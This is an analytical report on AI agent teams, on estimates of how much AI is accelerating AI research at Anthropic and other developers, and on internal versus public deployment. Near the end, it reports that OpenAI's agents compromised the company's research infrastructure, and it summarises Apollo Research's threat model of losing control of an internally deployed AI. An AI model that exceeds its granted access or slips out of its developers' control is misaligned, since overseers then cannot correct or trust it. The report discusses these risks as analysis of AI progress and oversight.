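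Newer models seem to coordinate better. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents left many proposed changes unmerged, especially in large groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. All the games were bad, which suggests that such projects still need human judgement even when the agents coordinate well.

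Searching for security flaws suits groups much better. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents didn't search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the experiment doesn't show that coordination made the search itself more efficient. The clearer benefit of coordination was that agents could decide where to look, build their own tools and specialise.

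Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, warns that people often use several agents where one would do better.

### Large teams in mathematics

Teams of agents have had their largest successes in mathematics. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026), dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

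Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that a platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared map of what remained to be proved. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents didn't edit each other's work.

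Martin and colleagues repeated the project with 1,000 agents and general tools, including a shared database for claiming tasks. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the second team used a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first project.

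The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first but wrote only about three times as many tokens an hour. Many agents may have spent much of their time waiting for earlier results or for Lean to finish checking, though a slower model could also explain the difference. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs used up the available memory, disk space or processing power, so they gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

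The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a much bigger job. About 100 mathematicians had published the original proof in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom Math's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) says that the team gave the agents an initial blueprint, so the agents didn't have to work out the whole structure themselves. The project also exposed a problem in one published argument and took another route around it.

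Unlike Fermat's theorem and the classification, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, had no existing human proof for agents to follow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time in total. Large teams can therefore compress a great deal of work on an open problem into a few days, but these figures don't show how much of that work was duplicated or how long a smaller team would have taken.

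Wasted work may also matter less as AI gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could one day launch a run like OpenAI's for a few dollars. At that price, a company could afford to duplicate a lot of work to save a little time, if it had enough chips.

### Why AI research is harder to divide

Machine-checked proof makes it unusually easy for agents to hand work to each other. A formal statement specifies exactly what the next agent must prove. Once Lean has verified the proof, any other agent can use the result without knowing who proved it or how many attempts failed. In the pipeline example, this would be a check that catches almost every error with no human effort. The main remaining danger is that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

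A typical result in AI research requires much more context than one in mathematics. Suppose one system reports that reordering the training text improves a small model by 2 percent. The next system needs information on how many orders the first one tried, whether the test questions had leaked into the training text, and whether the gain is likely to hold in a larger model. Rerunning the experiment takes computing time, and even a successful repeat may not show whether the gain will hold in a larger model. Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics, such as making a program faster without changing its output. Large teams of systems will probably work well there first, but the mathematics projects are weak evidence that they will work as well in the rest of AI research.

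Specialised and integrated systems also differ less than they did in 2019, because the teams that Epoch AI describes in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) often consist of several copies of one model. A developer can therefore give a sequential problem to one copy and a wide search to a thousand. Kim and colleagues' method chose the best arrangement for 87 percent of the cases held back for testing, so developers may be able to make that choice fairly well.

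Specialised research is unlikely to be much slower overall than integrated research, because a developer could use a single agent wherever dividing the work wastes time. Coordination is more likely to limit how much a company gains from adding copies, which matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

The limit could also change. Epoch AI predicted that developers would train agents to work together, whereas most earlier teams had relied on carefully written instructions. In the example at the start of this section, if such training raised λ from 0.46 back to 0.6, progress would begin to accelerate even if no individual agent became better at research.

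## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. This is the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on a lot of internal data. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

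### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

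The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also learned when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
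| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one method. Other reasonable methods give results as low as 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would be hardly any acceleration.

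Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit from its opening summary, which says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A model can improve a lot at problems with clear answers without improving as much at messy work. Anthropic's models also now get nearly full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

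METR guesses that AI causes perhaps about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so the 80 percent estimate is the hardest of its main figures to check.

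AI appears to be speeding up research mainly by helping people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The InnovationEval benchmark gave a similar result in October. Owen reports that AI agents were given the goal of matching a training method from a recent paper they had never seen. The method teaches a model to learn from its own mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, the best agents achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. A company can still benefit enormously from AI that would do poorly on this test if its researchers supply the ideas and AI does most of the work of testing them.

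METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Outsiders therefore cannot check whether METR had good evidence about, for example, the supply of compute for experiments. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed until AI has sped up the other parts of research.

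The redactions also cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic says it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain.

Two other facts affect how far the assessment can be trusted. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed both facts and acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

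### From twice the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used three steps to estimate a research uplift of about ten, meaning that people would have to work about ten times faster without AI to match what they achieve with it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and read only the redacted version.

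Cotra starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress, because companies also train models with more compute. Let s be the earlier growth rate of software efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute. Overall progress used to run at s + c. If it now runs at twice that rate while compute grows as before, software must be improving faster by a factor of

(2(s + c) − c) / s = 2 + c/s.

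The factor is 2.5 if compute provided a third of the earlier growth, and 3 if it provided half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress, the factor should be towards the lower end.

The next step goes from software progress to labour. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so Cotra assumes that

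speed of software progress ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a),

with a equal to one half, meaning that labour and compute matter equally. If experiment compute stays on its earlier path, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes the square of that in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce is growing only at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new speed. If the extra progress so far has made each further improvement 25 percent harder, then with labour at half the weight, uplift must rise by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. The uplift needed for software progress 2.5 times as fast then rises from 6.3 to 9.8, which is close to Cotra's ten.

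The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour:

| Weight of labour (a) | Uplift if software progress is 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast, and improvements are 25% harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 | 45 |

The less labour matters, the more of it Anthropic must have gained to produce the same acceleration. An uplift of 45 is hard to believe, given what METR found about AI's limits. If labour has a weight of only 0.3, more likely the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or something else caused part of it.

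Extra compute for experiments is an obvious candidate explanation. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs. If labour and compute matter equally, and Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier growth would have provided, the necessary uplift would be half as large, or about fivefold instead of Cotra's tenfold. Anthropic's experiment compute is therefore one of the most useful numbers it could publish.

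Cotra's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. At 0.5, as in the earlier example, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so extra labour alone could not make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, labour and compute are probably easier to substitute than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has also helped researchers get more out of each experiment.

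The uplift also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If compute provided a third of earlier growth and labour has half the weight, then before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a 1.3-fold speed-up in overall progress implies an uplift of only about 2.1, while a threefold speed-up implies 16. METR considers both speeds plausible, so its assessment doesn't show that the uplift is close to ten.

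Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved it by hiring any number of people. Some Anthropic staff informally estimate their own uplift from internal models at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation.

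### How reliable self-reports are

Agreement with self-reports is less reassuring because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in 2025, open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and experts had expected 38 to 39 percent, according to METR's summary as quoted by the education site 3Blue1Brown. Afterwards, the developers still felt that AI had made them faster.

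The tools have improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is now only of historical interest. But the gap between people's impressions and the measured result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

METR (2026) later ran a second trial and mainly found that this kind of experiment no longer works well. It requires developers to do some tasks without AI, and more of them now refused to take part on those terms. Those who did take part tended to leave out tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes a further problem, that METR could not reliably measure the time spent on each task when developers ran several AI agents at once. METR concluded that the result was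 an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools, and probably a lower bound.

So the experiments probably underestimate the effect, while surveys may overestimate it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value. For example, someone who makes six charts in the time two used to take is working three times as fast, but may have needed only two. Respondents estimated that AI let them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times as much for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the effects are this large.

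An outside estimate from about the same time was lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift in October. Anthropic's researchers had better models by then, some of them unreleased, and they probably use AI more skilfully than most people, which may explain part of the gap. But METR's published index doesn't show an acceleration large enough to raise uplift from 1.6 to 10 in about half a year. Some of the gap must come from differences in what people measured, or from errors in their estimates.

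### What eight times as much code means

Code output can be measured without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for research, assuming that each line of code is as valuable as before 2025 and no wordier. Kwa applied standard economic models of how coding combines with other work, and all of them gave a research uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

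One simple way to make this conversion is to treat coding and other research work like labour and compute in Cotra's formula. With equal weights, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding has a weight of one third, output doubles. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much coding work, and output doubles with equal weights.

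A commenter on Kwa's post considered the case where every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If researchers spent half their time on other work, even instant coding could only double their output of both research and code. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output therefore suggests that the company now uses more code for each piece of research, either because extra code is a useful substitute for other work or because much of it adds little.

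Another reader said AI let them test more product ideas in code, but they found good ones only about as often as before. If the same is true of Anthropic's researchers, they could be producing eight times as much code with a much smaller rise in discoveries. Kwa's result makes an uplift of 2 or 3 believable, but it offers little support for 10 unless AI also speeds up the parts of research that involve no coding.

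### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety and security report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some components of the work, but people were still involved, as in the 88 percent of code changes mentioned earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

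The steady index is stronger evidence than the 88 percent, because Google's index should have risen faster if AI had doubled the company's research progress. The 88 percent does not by itself cap the speed-up as Amdahl's law would if people still did that work in full, since a person may need only five minutes to steer a change that used to take two hours.

Google and Anthropic could both be right. They use different models and different indices, and Anthropic may have automated more of its research. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with that explanation, but also with the estimate for Anthropic being too high.

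Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded less sceptical in a November interview reported by The News International, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark and the October report could both be right. AI could have helped a lot with models that Google had not finished when it wrote the report, or it could have contributed to the gains without increasing their pace. But a remark in an interview about product launches is weaker evidence than an index, and he gave no figure that would show a change since October.

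### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic's public statements about how much AI is speeding up AI research have become stronger during 2026. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports, and both times it criticised how the company presented its evidence.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research would accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. Drexler's account gives reason to expect such an acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including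 internal tests of AI research ability.

The August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

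The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, to meet it Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

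On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected acceleration as much as observed acceleration. The statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's finding that progress has already doubled, though it does show what Anthropic's management expects next.

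The policy's baseline is also more demanding than METR's. It uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, while METR uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR says one reason its estimate could be too high is that the historical rate may have been unusually slow. If the policy's baseline is 20 percent faster than METR's, progress at twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline.

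### A higher rate, a single jump or growing acceleration

A year in which AI progress doubles could mean three different things for takeoff. Suppose an index that used to rise by 14 points a year rises by 28 in one year. Progress may have settled at a new rate, a single good idea may have caused a one-time jump, or the rate may have climbed throughout the year and still be climbing.

| What happened | Gain in the first six months | Gain in the whole year | Gain in the six months after that |
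|---|---|---|---|
| The rate doubled and stayed there | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| One jump of 14 points in the middle of the year | 7 before the jump, 21 after it | 28 | 7 |
| The rate rose steadily from 14 to 42 points a year | 10.5 | 28 | 24.5 |

By the end of the year, all three have produced the same total. Halfway through, the totals from the steady and rising rates differ by only 3.5 points. That difference is hard to see in real scores because they scatter too much. For example, the scores of record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's index strayed up to about 2.2 points from a straight line.

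Anthropic fitted a line to its earlier models' scores, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months' worth of progress. In the spring of 2026, a one-time jump looked like a good explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above the line. A larger training run could have produced such a jump without any lasting change in the speed of research.

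Unreleased models have made this explanation less likely. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone still fit a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this no longer holds once internal models are included. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public evidence therefore favours a lasting higher rate over a one-time jump, though it depends on a small number of models that outsiders cannot test.

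METR's published ratio is weak evidence about whether the acceleration is growing, because it compares one average rate with another and would be the same whether the new rate was steady or still rising. Cotra's argument suggests that AI's contribution must be increasing in either case, because ideas get harder to find, but this is an inference from a model of research, not something METR measured.

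A more direct approach is to fit different curves to the scores and see which fits best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to much faster kinds of growth. It repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, one of which fills in the gaps between releases because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Three of the four measures of AI ability had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models. This acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up research, since a new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research that leads to it.

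The most dramatic forecasts assume the acceleration will keep growing. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations are reasonable if the acceleration compounds, but the published index is not yet enough to distinguish compounding from a one-time doubling of the rate. Some other forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

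The models that Anthropic builds by the spring of 2027 should be more informative. In the example above, the three patterns differ by at least 7 points over the following six months, well beyond the usual scatter. The difference will be visible only if Anthropic keeps sharing scores for unreleased models and the benchmarks are still hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

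## Automated researchers kept inside AI companies or sold to everyone

Some of the acceleration at Anthropic probably came from models that nobody outside the company could use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. A developer could keep its best automated researchers internal and share only their results, such as finished models, or it could sell research ability as a service that many firms build on.

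Even when a developer sells a model, its own staff can still do more with it than customers can. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

### Who gains speed

Suppose the world has enough chips for 100 units of AI research labour, and research speed grows with labour to the power of 0.6, the value of λ in earlier examples. One company with all 100 units works at a speed of about 15.8. If ten companies have 10 units each, each works at about 4.0, or a quarter as fast. Together they could reach 40, but only if they shared every result and never duplicated each other's work. Selling research tools therefore lets more companies speed up their research, but it makes the whole field faster only if the buyers also share what they find.

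| | Kept inside | Sold as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Who speeds up | The developer first, others when results come out | Every buyer that can afford it, possibly including rivals |
| How methods spread | Staff moves, leaks and imitation of finished products | The same ways, plus whatever buyers publish or build |
| What outsiders can see | What the developer chooses to publish | What the tool can do, what it costs and how it fails |

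Offering a service also lets rivals train their own models on its answers. Developers call this distillation, and Anthropic tries to block it.

### The developer's choice over chips

A chip that serves customers cannot run internal research at the same time, but it earns money for more chips. Suppose each chip that serves customers for a year pays for half a new one. A company with 100,000 chips could sell for a year, then put its 150,000 chips into research. By the end of the third year it would have done 300,000 chip-years of research, the same as if it had never sold anything. After that it would be ahead. More generally, if each chip pays for ρ new chips in a year, selling for the first year wins when the company has more than

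1 + 1/ρ years

before the outcome is settled. A company that expects a takeoff within two years would therefore keep these chips for itself. The formula is generous to selling, because it ignores the fact that early discoveries make later research faster.

Investors' money can replace revenue from customers for a while. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That would cover about two years of computing at the company's third-quarter rate of spending, or about one year if spending keeps quadrupling annually. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Few investors would keep funding such spending without sales or a strong prospect of them.

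Most companies will do some of both, and the best split can change quickly. Let V be the value to a company of using all its chips for research, and R the value of selling all of their time. Suppose that four times as many chips make research worth twice as much. If x is the share of chips that goes to research, the total value is

V√x + R(1 − x), which is greatest when x = (V / 2R)².

| Value of research relative to sales (V/R) | Best share of chips for research |
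|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 or more | 100% |

Doubling the value of research can thus move a company from selling most of its capacity to selling none. The real shift should be less abrupt, because as a company withdraws chips from the market, customers will bid more for the remaining ones.

Better AI also raises R by making chips more valuable to customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If a later model's workers each produced $50 of work an hour, roughly an American office wage, the chip could earn 250 times its present rent. Internal use becomes the better choice only if AI improves faster at AI research than at work customers will pay for. Todd found that chip rents rose about 30 percent in four months in early 2026, after years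 of falling by about 30 percent annually, which suggests outside demand was growing strongly too.

Internal use has nonetheless grown very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The median had been about $50 a day in April, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Over 250 working days, the August rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. If OpenAI is short of chips, this is roughly the revenue it gives up by using the AI itself instead of selling it. AI agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of OpenAI's research staff.

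When a company restricts some of its internal research, the freed computing power may go to its other research rather than to customers. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. The company concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise".

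### Selling research tools to rivals

How much a leading AI company loses by selling its AI to a rival depends on what the rival already has. Suppose the leader's AI makes research three times as fast and the rival's own AI makes it 2.5 times as fast. Buying the leader's AI would speed up the rival's research by only 20 percent. If the rival's own AI made research only 1.5 times as fast, buying the leader's would double the rival's speed. A company therefore benefits most from keeping a research tool private when no competitor has anything close to it.

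A company that sells its AI also learns from how customers use it, which it can't do if it uses the AI only internally. Drexler argues that developers who pool what they learn from many deployed systems can have a decisive advantage, as when a maker of self-driving cars learns from millions of miles of driving a day.

Anthropic tried a compromise in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public but planned to make it covertly less helpful with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers were furious, mainly about the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised within two days. It kept the limit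 but made it visible, passing requests for help with frontier AI development to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The limit probably did little to slow large rivals. They have their own models, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Opus 4.8 scored only four points below Fable 5 on a widely used index. Academic groups had fewer alternatives. The article also objected to the limit on principle, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing software on Windows.

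Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, thought Anthropic had the rule backwards. He argued that a company that wants to slow recursive improvement should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard claimed the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a close rival could use the model to overtake the leader. Still, his rule would keep the leader from extending its lead, which Anthropic's rule could help it do.

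### Release gaps and access tiers

AI companies use their leading models internally for months before releasing them, Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an article for AI Frontiers. They cite, for example, OpenAI's plan to wait months before releasing a model that performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The gap was about as long for Claude Mythos Preview. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with it. Selected organisations got access in early April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the first public model of this class came out on 9 June, so Anthropic's staff had one at least ten weeks before the public did. Outsiders have to infer most such dates. OpenAI's staff's spending on AI rose steeply in late July, so Willison guesses that they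 got Astra then. The public had it by early September.

The gaps between internal use and public release don't show a clear trend towards longer secrecy. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022, but that period includes time before the model was ready for staff to use. However, companies now make more progress during the gap. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast, a ten-week head start is worth as much as a twenty-week one used to be.

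Access to released models now comes in tiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, whose safeguards pass many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

The tiers withhold little general research ability. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research by AI agents. It describes safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but does not mention the June limit on AI development. Most users of the earlier Fable 5 never noticed any restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95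 percent of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model.

### How quickly others catch up

Competition, staff moves and imitation could make secrecy much less valuable. One measure of this is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a home graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stayed at a fixed level of capability.

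Many American firms already build on open models from China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the practice, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, so some of the models also help write other companies' software. The chairs consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

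Falling prices also spread research ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $1,000 job costs $77 after one year and about $6 after two. The rate varies a lot between tests. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

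Firms with more chips do research faster, even when AI is cheap and its weights are open. A firm with 100 chips can run the same open model as a firm with 100,000, but it gets a thousandth of the AI labour. With λ at 0.6, its research is about 63 times slower. When the price of a given ability falls 13-fold, both firms can run 13 times as many copies, so the ratio between them stays the same.

People also carry methods between companies when they change jobs. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, while Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, left. In a video for investors, Anthropic's Tom Brown called the company's advantage in software efficiency "hard to replicate", though he had an obvious reason to tell investors that the lead would last. The four-month lag suggests that rivals either learn such methods or find substitutes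 fairly soon.

But that lag comes from a period when the leaders sold their best models within months. Rivals could test them, see what was possible and train on their answers. If the leaders stopped selling, rivals could do none of this, and the lag could grow. Staff moves might also spread less knowledge if AI agents found most of the new methods and few people understood them. The record of fast imitation is therefore much weaker evidence about a world in which companies keep their best automated researchers inside than about one of early releases.

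### Secret use and the reporting rules

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described two dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The first is that a developer might use an AI system with harmful aims for its research and lose control of the system. This could happen if, for example, a model that prepares training data passed its faults on to its successors. The second is that a small group might gather enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

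In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. An outsider who could test only released products could not have found this out.

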